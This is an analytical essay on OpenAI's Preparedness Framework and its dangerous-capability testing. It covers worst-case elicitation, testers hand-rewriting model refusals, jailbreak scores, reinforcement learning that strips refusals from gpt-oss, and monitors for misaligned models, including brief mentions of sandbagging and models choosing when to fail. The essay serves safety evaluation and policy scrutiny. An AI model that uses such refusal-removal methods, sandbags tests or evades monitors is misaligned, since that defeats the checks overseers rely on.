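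The framework permits the second approach but doesn't require testers to study a safety measure and add methods designed to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a team trains its defence against an attack and then tests it with the same attack, it will probably overestimate the defence. Mowshowitz, like Wentworth, worried that OpenAI might do this with its own tests. In one sample test, safety measures stop the model from completing any freelance jobs, and Mowshowitz wondered what measure could do that without better scaffolding undoing it.

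OpenAI's earlier account of red teaming GPT-4 is closer to the adaptive ideal. It describes several rounds of red teaming as OpenAI added new layers of mitigation, with testing and refining each time. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure what a model could do even when it refused, so they overrode refusals by hand. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a person replaced the sentence with one promising to make a plan, and the model continued from there. In one phishing run, they did this for ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. This is a way to estimate pre-mitigation risk, but it gives little evidence of how well the refusals would hold up in public use, because an ordinary ChatGPT user can't rewrite the model's replies.

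Perhaps OpenAI thought its staff would attack the safety measures without being told to. In the Indianapolis Business Journal's story, Mądry's ideal recruit asks, "How can I mess with this set of rules?" Such a person would be unlikely to repeat a request that the model had just refused. But the right attitude isn't enough, as his field learned in 2020 when attacks broke all thirteen defences. A written requirement would not have guaranteed better attacks, but an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI met it.

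The public was another source of adaptive attacks. OpenAI planned to update the scorecard with the misuse it observed and with findings from outside red teamers. Users are inventive at getting around refusals, so OpenAI would learn a good deal about phishing this way, but with biological weapons, the first misuse it observed might be a catastrophic attack.

### Measurement and publication

At the Senate forum, Mądry called for measurements in place of hypothetical scenarios, and in Axios he called for more science, but neither request is specific to robustness research. In the December talk, he set a strict standard of evidence for saying that a risk is not yet real. That standard is more distinctive of the field, because worst-case tests can miss failures and so understate risk.

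His slides for NIST are a better clue. In them, Mądry asks how to approach machine learning where safety is critical, and calls robust control theory "a powerful lens". This branch of engineering designs controllers, such as those for aircraft, that keep working across a stated range of disturbances. His "case in point" is adversarial robustness, and the slides show the ordinary training objective above its worst-case counterpart. He evidently saw the worst-case objective as useful well beyond image classifiers, which makes it more believable that he brought it to OpenAI. However, the slides are undated, and they are about making models reliable, which is a different problem from working out how much harm a capable model could do.

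The scorecard is also much cruder than a robustness benchmark. Robust accuracy is a percentage, so researchers can say by how many points one network beats another. OpenAI's four levels have an order but no defined distances between them, so an average of "low" and "critical" would be meaningless. Finding the highest level requires only an order, so someone who had settled on four verbal levels would have had a good reason to base the overall rating on the worst category, even if they had never heard of adversarial examples.

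OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative. Robustness researchers also set somewhat arbitrary limits on how much an image can be changed, but once they state a limit, another laboratory can run the same test and try to lower the model's score. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the scorecard's tests, because OpenAI published neither the questions nor the methods.

Mądry's talk went further toward publication than the framework did. He said OpenAI planned to make at least some versions of its monthly reports public, though it might have to be careful with information about what its models could do. That caution makes sense, because a detailed public test of weapons knowledge might help people trying to build weapons, and developers could train their models on the answers. OpenAI could more safely have promised to report how long its testers worked on a model and how much fine-tuning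 they did, much as Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to list the attacks they tried, with the settings and the number of steps.

OpenAI would rely on auditors to reproduce its results or review its methods. Auditors can see material too dangerous to publish, so this is a sensible substitute for publication, but it gives far fewer people a chance to find mistakes. Independent checking is scarce even when the code is public. Carlini and colleagues count only one paper retesting existing defences for every ten that propose a new one.

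### Who had these habits before October 2023?

Robustness researchers took much of their method, including the idea of an adaptive adversary, from computer security. OpenAI also drew on security directly. In the GPT-4 system card, it borrowed a definition of red teamers as people who "seek to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". The people who did that work would have found a worst-case rule natural, regardless of who led Preparedness.

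The requirement to fine-tune has a more specific history. In March 2023, OpenAI excluded custom fine-tuning from the scope of its GPT-4 system card. ARC could not fine-tune the model for its tests of self-replication, and OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to do so before anyone could reliably judge the risk. That summer, Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results "do not upper-bound the risk" and that anyone assessing a planned model should consider the most powerful agents people might build from it. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 then included fine-tuning in its tests.

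In December, OpenAI adopted a rule that filled the gap it had described in its report nine months earlier. No known document says that ARC's work led to the rule. But ARC was testing OpenAI's models for one of the same dangers, so its work is a much more direct possible influence than research on image classifiers.

ARC had not yet followed its own advice. In a pilot study, Kinniment and colleagues ran each of four agents once on each of twelve tasks, with the models set to answer as predictably as possible. This was far from a search for the worst case. OpenAI's contribution was to turn the advice into a standing commitment that covered four kinds of risk and had consequences for release.

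| Practice | Carlini and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI on GPT-4, March 2023 | Kinniment and colleagues, summer 2023 | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the strongest result | Yes, for each input | No scoring rule, but experts searched for failures | Advice for risk assessments | Yes, the "worst known case" |
| Fine-tune the model for the misuse | Does not apply | Out of scope | Left for future work | Yes |
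| Compare versions with and without safeguards | Yes, to check the attack | Yes, early and launch versions | Testers overrode refusals by hand | Yes, with separate grades |
| Design new attacks for each safeguard | Yes | Partly, through repeated red teaming | Outside the study's aims | No explicit requirement |
| State the attacker's resources | Yes | Partly, in ARC's tests | Yes, task by task | No |
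| Release code and models for outsiders to test | Yes | No | No | No, but auditors may reproduce results |

In the framework, OpenAI most fully adopted the practices that other people around the company were already using or recommending. It adopted little of robustness researchers' most distinctive advice, which was on adaptive attacks, stated limits and public release. If Mądry's field had been the main source of the testing rules, one would expect the opposite.

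The weakness in that argument is that the framework is a policy document for directors, staff and the public. A very small team wrote it in about two months, and OpenAI intended to update the details often, so a robustness researcher might well have left attack budgets and scoring formulas for a technical paper. The omission of adaptive attacks is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI included 21 sample tests. None of them describes an attack designed to get past a particular safety measure, although the guidelines that Mądry co-wrote call testing against adaptive adversaries the most important section of any paper that proposes a defence.

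## Did OpenAI's tests look for the worst case, as promised?

OpenAI promised in the 2023 framework to grade each model by its "worst known case", which included versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. From the beginning, it tested versions that would answer dangerous questions. But for most of its models, it has published little evidence that it also trained versions to be good at the kind of misuse being tested. It came much closer to keeping its promise in August 2025, when it was about to release a model that anyone could download and retrain.

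### GPT-4 and biological threats

The Preparedness team's first large test, published in January 2024, measured whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack more than the internet already does. Mądry was one of its 13 authors, and so was Steven Adler, who later left OpenAI and became a critic of its testing.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, from the initial idea to release. Outside experts scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. The tasks tested only whether people could find and organise information, and did not involve making anything.

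With GPT-4, the biologists scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. People with the model did not work faster, find the tasks easier or give more original answers. None of the differences was statistically significant under the test OpenAI used, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

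The team tried hard to draw out what the model could do. It taught participants how to prompt a language model, warned them about typical errors and described common ways around refusals. The biologists also got a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly.

The students used the ordinary version of the model. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the biologists', and OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safety measures. The framework's high level for CBRN is about people with basic training, and the students were the closest to that group in the study. So the group that mattered most for the next risk level used a more restricted model than the experts did. OpenAI had a sensible reason for this, since it let only vetted experts use the research version, under supervision at a secure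 site. But as a result, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 came from expertise and how much from refusals.

The research version also fell short of the framework's full "worst known case". OpenAI described it as a model that doesn't refuse, not as one with extra training in biology. It had no browsing or data analysis tools, which OpenAI said could have made it noticeably more useful. Participants worked alone in sessions of up to five hours, whereas a group of attackers could share the work and take months. The time limit probably made little difference to the scores, because only two of the 100 participants failed to finish.

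### Average uplift and the few who succeed

The biologists' mean gain of 0.88 points could mean that all 25 did slightly better, or that five gained 4.4 points each and the other 20 gained nothing. The second result would be far more worrying.

OpenAI saw the problem and also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences weren't significant either. On one task, 1 of the 25 biologists without the model reached it, compared with 4 of the 25 with the model. The groups were so small that even this fourfold increase in dangerous successes could be due to chance. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five people would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

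The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the results should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He objected mainly to a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find a few differences by luck, so the correction sets a stricter standard for each one. With ten comparisons, each difference must have less than a 0.5% probability of arising by chance, instead of the usual 5%. OpenAI applied the correction to its many combinations of measure, task and group. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

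Marcus argued that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test, because the study was about whether the model makes people more accurate, and that a single planned test needs no correction. He also pointed out that the biologists did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison overstates his case because the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain a few stronger biologists would tend to do better on every task. His objection to the correction is much stronger, because the correction protects against false alarms, while a team looking for catastrophic risks should worry more about missing a real one.

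OpenAI is not known to have replied to Marcus, but it had already conceded much of this in the study. It wrote that false negatives could be "much more costly than false positives" when testing for danger, and that its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects. It also said that nobody yet knew how much uplift would be dangerous. These caveats undercut the words "at most" in OpenAI's summary. A small study with an imperfectly elicited model can show some uplift but can't set an upper limit on it, just as a failed attack on an image classifier can't prove that the classifier is robust.

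The test measured average uplift, with some worst-case features. A stricter version would have chosen one main measure in advance, added tools, and given the research model to vetted people with basic training.

### The scorecards of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI published ratings for GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after releasing the model. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model rates borderline medium for persuasion before mitigation and low in the other three categories. Its overall rating is medium, because the highest category decides. OpenAI kept to this part of the rule in the models that followed:

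| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low | Medium |
| o1, late 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Over those six months, the number of categories rated medium rose from one to four while the overall rating stayed the same, so someone who read only the last column would have missed almost everything that changed. SaferAI had warned in its feedback on the framework that using the maximum as the overall rating misses risks that build up across categories, and these results support this warning.

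OpenAI also rated the persuasion category by its worse result. GPT-4o's voice conversations shifted people's opinions only 65% as much as conversations with a human, so OpenAI rated the voice mode low. The text mode was no more persuasive than professional writers on average, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated it just inside medium. OpenAI therefore rated the whole category medium.

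The GPT-4o biology test fixed one of the flaws in the January study, which could not show what novices would do with a less restricted model. This time, OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a specially trained version that did not refuse.

The cards also gave some details about effort that the framework had left out. In the cybersecurity tests, GPT-4o got 10 attempts at each of 172 hacking puzzles, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported higher limits of 12 attempts and 60 rounds, and o3-mini solved 61% of the high-school puzzles, 21% of the college ones and 21% of the professional ones. The higher limits and changes to the set of puzzles may explain some of the improvement, though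 o3-mini was also much better at programming.

Small choices about software could matter even more. In a test of routine laboratory work on a computer, a version of o3-mini without safety training failed every attempt at one ordering task with OpenAI's standard software, but succeeded 92% of the time with software that let it operate a web browser. A team that had tried only the standard software would have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

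OpenAI openly acknowledged this kind of error in the o3-mini card. It repeated the aim of testing the "worst known case" and warned several times that its results were only a lower bound on what the model could do, since better prompts, more fine-tuning or longer runs would probably bring out more. This is the correct way to read a worst-case test, but the warning is a little awkward because OpenAI used the same results to show that the model was safe to release and added no margin for what it had missed.

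One group of results shows how hard it is to apply a worst-case rule to human judgement. Ten nuclear and radiological experts held 123 conversations with a version of o3-mini that did not refuse, and rated 8 of them as high risk. Other experts then reviewed those eight and lowered all of them to medium or low. If OpenAI had used the highest rating, o3-mini would have been rated high risk in CBRN because of eight ratings that later reviewers rejected. But reviewing only the high ratings can only make a model look safer, and OpenAI did not report a similar review of the 61 conversations that experts had rated low.

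### With and without safety measures

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that AI companies should report test results from both before and after they apply safety measures, and that most report only one set. OpenAI did fairly well on this in the o3-mini card, which gives both sets for many of the tests. The Safety Advisory Group still gave the protected model the same risk levels as the unprotected one, "to err on the side of caution". This was stricter than the framework required, since OpenAI was allowed to count safety measures when deciding on a release.

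The tests of the safety measures were less demanding. With its safety measures in place, o3-mini reliably refused to answer the long biology questions, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to someone trying to get around the refusals. OpenAI tested that separately with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals). On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, o3-mini scored a perfect 1. On StrongReject, an academic test in which OpenAI counted only the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request, it scored 0.73.

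That second score is close to what a robustness researcher would want, but OpenAI did not report it for every model. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published a month later, gives the average over all the jailbreaks instead. OpenAI explained that a score based on the strongest jailbreaks is more sensitive to mistakes by the automatic grader. This is plausible, but OpenAI could have kept the harder measure and had people check the few results that mattered.

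Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI did take the pessimistic reading. Deep research browses the web, so it sometimes found material that gave away part of the answer to a hacking puzzle. OpenAI checked whether the model would reach the high level if puzzles solved with that help counted, and found that it would not.

### Did OpenAI fine-tune its best models for misuse?

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for a dangerous task. But he could not tell from its public reports whether OpenAI was keeping the commitment.

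The dispute is about two kinds of training. A company can train a model to stop refusing, so that it answers dangerous questions with whatever ability it already has. It can also train the model on biology or hacking, which may make it better at them. The framework called for "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with the safety measures left out, and that wording most naturally means the second kind of training.

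OpenAI clearly tested models without their safeguards. It said that the unprotected version of o3-mini had been "actively post-trained to be helpful" even when a request would lead to an unsafe answer. Evidence of custom training for the tests is scarce. In the GPT-4o and o3-mini cards, OpenAI wrote that it had used such training "where relevant", without specifying where. The o3-mini card's table for the laboratory test includes a fine-tuned GPT-4o, but no fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini. The fine-tuned GPT-4o completed one of the three tasks 10% of the time and failed the other two, so this older model was a poor guide to what the newer ones could do. The deep research card mentions custom training as part of the general aim, but lists only custom software and prompts as methods actually used.

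The Financial Times took up the complaint in April 2025, in an article by Cristina Criddle, which Goldbach (2025) reposted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Criddle reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model and had never said how o1 or o3-mini would score after such training. "If it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know," Adler told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for methods such as fine-tuning, but that it was confident its own methods were the best it could do and that it described them openly in its reports.

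OpenAI was right that there was no agreed method, but the framework didn't require one. It called for testing the worst *known* case, so OpenAI only had to use the best methods it knew. Attackers won't wait for an agreed method either. Cost would have been a better defence. According to the article, this kind of testing requires outside experts, special datasets, engineers and a lot of computing power, and OpenAI would have had to repeat the work for every major model.

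The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its promise. The company had committed to running the tests but not to publishing all of them, and it may have fine-tuned newer models without saying so. Still, a reader of the o3-mini card would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had not trained that model for each kind of misuse, and OpenAI did not say that it had when it replied to the Financial Times.

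Criddle also reported that OpenAI was spending less time on tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said they discovered some dangerous abilities only two months in. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedules to automation and other efficiencies. Automated tests can run faster, but a worst-case search depends on people finding methods that nobody has automated yet, and that takes time.

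Days after the article, OpenAI published the 2025 framework. Adler objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Overall, though, he was glad that the company had updated the framework.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, commented on Adler's post that his team had been asking for fine-tuning since 2022, when it was helping to start testing for dangerous capabilities. He recalled thinking then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them, and said everyone had agreed that it would come eventually. This is also relevant to the framework's origins, because by his account people who tested for dangerous capabilities were asking for fine-tuning at least a year before Mądry joined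 OpenAI.

### Training gpt-oss to do harm

Four months after telling the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe, OpenAI published its own. It was about to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and train further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what a skilled attacker might do with the larger model.

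They described the attacker as a person or group with technical expertise, good data on the harmful subject, and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to train an equally capable model from scratch. The 2023 framework had no such description. A stated budget at least lets outsiders argue that the real attacker would have more or less money.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and rewards its successes. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped to nearly zero with little effect on its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions and find errors in laboratory procedures while browsing the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

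They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the high level in every category. They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about creating threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. The retrained version still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

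The training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it mostly failed for ordinary reasons such as poor time management or stopping too soon. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The researchers also checked whether more effort would change the answer, much as Carlini and colleagues recommend for image classifiers. They let the model choose among several possible next steps, trained it on another model's successful solutions, and gave it more attempts. None of the extra training or step-selection methods raised the hacking scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's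 network probably couldn't.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI released it. Their comparison with other open models probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. The team lacked the capacity to retrain those models in the same way, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the other models had no web browsing in a key biology test. With the same treatment, they would presumably have scored higher.

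The researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, except in the hacking tests, where they used the public version, which almost never refused. They did not train o3 for biology or hacking. Their argument works for gpt-oss if OpenAI was right to place scores like o3's below the high level. But it does not show what o3 could have done after the same training, which was Adler's question about OpenAI's best models.

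They also acknowledged that their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and that the model might have improved with more elaborate software or with the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had removed from its original training data. They warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, could eventually reach the high level.

METR, in its review of the method, did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

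The gpt-oss study looks more like adversarial robustness research than any other test OpenAI ran under either framework, and there is a plausible personal connection. Eric Wallace, one of its two lead authors, had written about defending language models against prompt injection in 2024 and went on to lead the GPT-Red work in 2026. Mądry had left the Preparedness team a year before the study. He is neither an author nor one of the many people thanked in it, though two early members of his team, Tejal Patwardhan and Kevin Liu, are thanked for their feedback. If robustness research influenced the study, it more likely did so through Wallace than through Mądry's earlier influence on the team.

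OpenAI also had a practical reason to go so much further with gpt-oss. Anyone could retrain the model the day it came out, and OpenAI could not take it back. To retrain o3 in the same way, an attacker would first have to steal it. It makes sense to test the more likely attack more thoroughly, and Gilmer and colleagues had urged robustness researchers to think about attackers in this way. But the framework's rule made no exception for models whose weights stay private. Their unprotected scores determined how well OpenAI had to guard them against theft, so the version to test was the one a thief could produce by retraining.

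### An ability OpenAI could not measure

By 2026, elicitation affected which safeguards a model needed. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated high in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, that rating also called for safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that had also shown they could work independently over long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

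Whatever the wording meant, OpenAI's reading reverses the burden of proof. A tester looking for the worst case who has no good test for an ability has to allow that the model may have it. OpenAI instead required evidence of the ability before the safeguards applied, although it had no reliable way to detect it. By the standard of evidence Mądry set in December 2023, the lack of a test does not justify declaring that a risk is not yet real.

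## What survived of the 2023 design in the 2025 revision and the 2026 Astra decision?

In April 2025, nine months after Mądry left the Preparedness team, OpenAI replaced the 2023 framework with a second version. Under it, OpenAI still tested models for a few dangerous abilities and tied restrictions to the results. OpenAI dropped some of the features that resemble robustness research, including the search for unknown unknowns and the general promise to fine-tune models for misuse. It also added features, such as explicit threat models, that are closer to the field's practice than anything in the original. The hardest case under the new rules came in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have reached the highest level of danger in cybersecurity.

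### A shorter list of risks

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company put a number on the deaths that would count as a disaster, which it had not done in 2023. "Severe harm" now meant killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI would track a risk only if it met five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
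2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
3. Severe: the harm would reach the scale just described.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could practically undo it.

OpenAI wrote that a similar document from Meta had partly informed these criteria. Three Tracked Categories met the criteria. The Research Categories, a second list, covered abilities that OpenAI could not yet measure rigorously, or that mattered mainly because they could weaken its safeguards.

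| 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, in research |
| Persuasion | Handled outside the framework |
| Unknown unknowns | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards, both in research |

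OpenAI argued that it already banned political manipulation with its products, that many of the remedies for AI persuasion lay with society as a whole, and that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that people influenced by a very persuasive model might not want to undo what it had done, so the harm could be irremediable in practice. This is a good objection to dropping the old critical level, but it has less force for the borderline-medium persuasion that OpenAI had measured in GPT-4o. A year later, OpenAI (2026) did cover harmful manipulation in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it published to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

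The 2025 revision also removed the low and medium levels. OpenAI said they had played no part in running its Preparedness work, which is believable because a medium rating had never blocked a release. Mowshowitz still regretted losing them because they had let outsiders see where a model stood and track how that changed. OpenAI's scorecards support him, since they show medium ratings spreading from GPT-4o to deep research, which the new system would have hidden by listing all of those models only as below High.

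The biological category also lost most of its scale of attacker skill, which had been one of the closer resemblances to robustness research. Of the three steps (expert, basic training, anyone), only the middle one remains. A model now reaches High if it meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background create a known threat. It reaches Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering or synthesis itself once connected to equipment.

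Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that could be anywhere from a hundred potential attackers to a million. OpenAI's 2024 biology study had the same problem when it averaged over participants, and the new wording does not solve it.

### The worst case that an expected attacker could reach

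In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. In 2025 it promised to approximate the ability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers would use the model's most powerful settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refused. How much further they went would depend on the access an attacker was likely to have. For example, they might fine-tune a model if OpenAI planned to release its weights. OpenAI did this four months later in its gpt-oss study.

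The new rule is arguably better robustness thinking because it starts from what a particular attacker can do, which the 2023 rule left out. A customer who can reach a model only through OpenAI's website cannot retrain its weights, so testing a retrained version would overstate what that customer could do.

A thief could retrain a stolen model, though. OpenAI discussed theft at length in its 2025 security controls but not in its rules for eliciting a model's abilities. A team following the new rule could therefore rate a model below High, and guard it accordingly, without having tried retraining it, which is the first thing a thief would try.

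In the change log, OpenAI describes the revision as providing "more detail" on elicitation and does not mention that it narrowed a commitment. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning promise all along, which is a slightly stronger claim than the public record supports.

OpenAI did write down one of the robustness field's main lessons. It said it would treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, and would take the uncertainty into account. Stein-Perlman agreed about the lower bound but asked what followed from it, because the tests are meant to establish that a model is *not* too dangerous. One answer is a safety buffer. Suppose a model scores 45 on a test where 50 counts as High, and better prompts and tools have typically added 10 points within a few months of release. With a 10-point buffer, a tester would already treat the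 model as High. OpenAI mentioned no buffer, so readers can't tell how it takes the uncertainty into account.

### Two reports instead of two scores

The paired scores also disappeared. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the old scorecard had become a Capabilities Report, which covers what a model can do. A new Safeguards Report covers the protections around the model. OpenAI called its earlier method of rerunning the same tests on the protected model "flawed".

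Stein-Perlman agreed, because a rerun does not show whether jailbreaks can get around the safeguards. A reader of the robustness literature on adaptive attacks could have made the same criticism in 2023.

Under the new procedure, OpenAI lists the ways in which a planned release could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure whether they work. Against malicious users, it can argue that nobody can get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch those who do, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI suggested several kinds of evidence:

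- attacks by people and by automated systems, scored by how much success the attackers achieve for the resources they spend;
- public bounties for jailbreaks;
- the time OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak;
- for monitoring, an AI agent that testers have trained to be as hostile as they like, to see whether the monitors catch it.

The 2023 framework did not state an attacker's budget, and scoring attacks against the attacker's resources fills that gap. The list of possible safeguards includes adversarial training, the method Mądry used to harden his digit classifier. OpenAI described all of this as illustration, so none of it is binding, but it is closer to what Carlini and colleagues asked for than anything OpenAI wrote while Mądry ran the team.

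That makes it hard to use as evidence of his influence. People trained in robustness may well have helped write it, but the only precedent OpenAI named for the pair of reports was Anthropic's updated policy. As in 2023, the documented borrowings are from other AI companies.

Stein-Perlman thought the new structure was clearer and more sensible, and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, a subject that had got one sentence in 2023. But OpenAI never stated what level of assurance it required. It would release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it didn't say whether safeguards that a skilled team could break in ten hours would be sufficient, or whether breaking them had to take a thousand. Stein-Perlman concluded that without such a standard, the document isn't much of a commitment. The 2023 rule, that a model with safeguards in place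 must rate medium or below, was based on a poor test but at least specified a result the model had to achieve.

Stein-Perlman was also unhappy with some of the suggested evidence about misaligned models. A model that misbehaves very rarely could pass every behavioural test and still do something catastrophic in use. This is the one-in-a-billion failure problem again, made harder because the model might be choosing when to fail.

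### Unknown unknowns

OpenAI dropped the search for unknown unknowns without listing the change in its change log. The change follows fairly directly from the five criteria. A risk that nobody has identified fails the first two because it has no known path to harm and no test.

Critics disagreed about removing the category. Stein-Perlman welcomed the change, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework after someone discovered a new danger, whereas the old approach had treated undiscovered dangers as a threat in themselves. He doubted that anyone could defend against a very capable AI by listing its possible moves.

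They were partly talking about different things. The row on the scorecard made no sense, but it was reasonable to assign a team to look for unknown categories of risk. OpenAI kept a weaker version of that search by promising to review its categories periodically and when it learned something significant.

### Does the text guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, asked what the framework obliges anyone at OpenAI to do. They borrowed their method from affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way of describing what an object makes possible for its user. In the terms they used, a speed-limit sign "requests" that drivers slow down, while a locked gate "refuses" to let them through. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage,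 refuse or allow an action, of which only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed.

They did this for three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The framework lets leadership approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, so they classed it as allowing the chief executive to override advice. It also denies the group any power to "filibuster", which they classed as refusing to let the group block a decision. The board may reverse a decision where necessary but is not required to, so they classed this as a request. They also compared the Tracked Categories with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT, and found that OpenAI did not prioritize evaluating 21 of them.

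They concluded that the framework requests some safety measures and demands none. This conclusion follows partly from their method. One of their reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that reasoning no voluntary policy could demand anything. The count of 21 also includes risks such as environmental harm and unfair discrimination, which OpenAI never meant the framework to cover. They also fault OpenAI for encouraging the release of models with medium capabilities, but the 2023 rules had permitted such releases too.

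The finding about the chief executive is more useful because it doesn't depend on the file format and applies equally to the 2023 framework, which had the same clause about filibusters. Coggins and colleagues also pointed out a new provision that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To use it, OpenAI must publicly admit that it is doing so, remain more protective than the competitor and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk. Stein-Perlman liked these conditions but did not trust OpenAI to meet them.

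### Astra reaches the critical level

On 7 August 2026 the framework's most serious provisions applied for the first time. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before.

A model can meet the threshold by finding and building working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It can also meet it by inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The second condition has hardly changed since 2023. The 2025 wording of the first is close to the original but easier to satisfy, because the original required success across all software projects.

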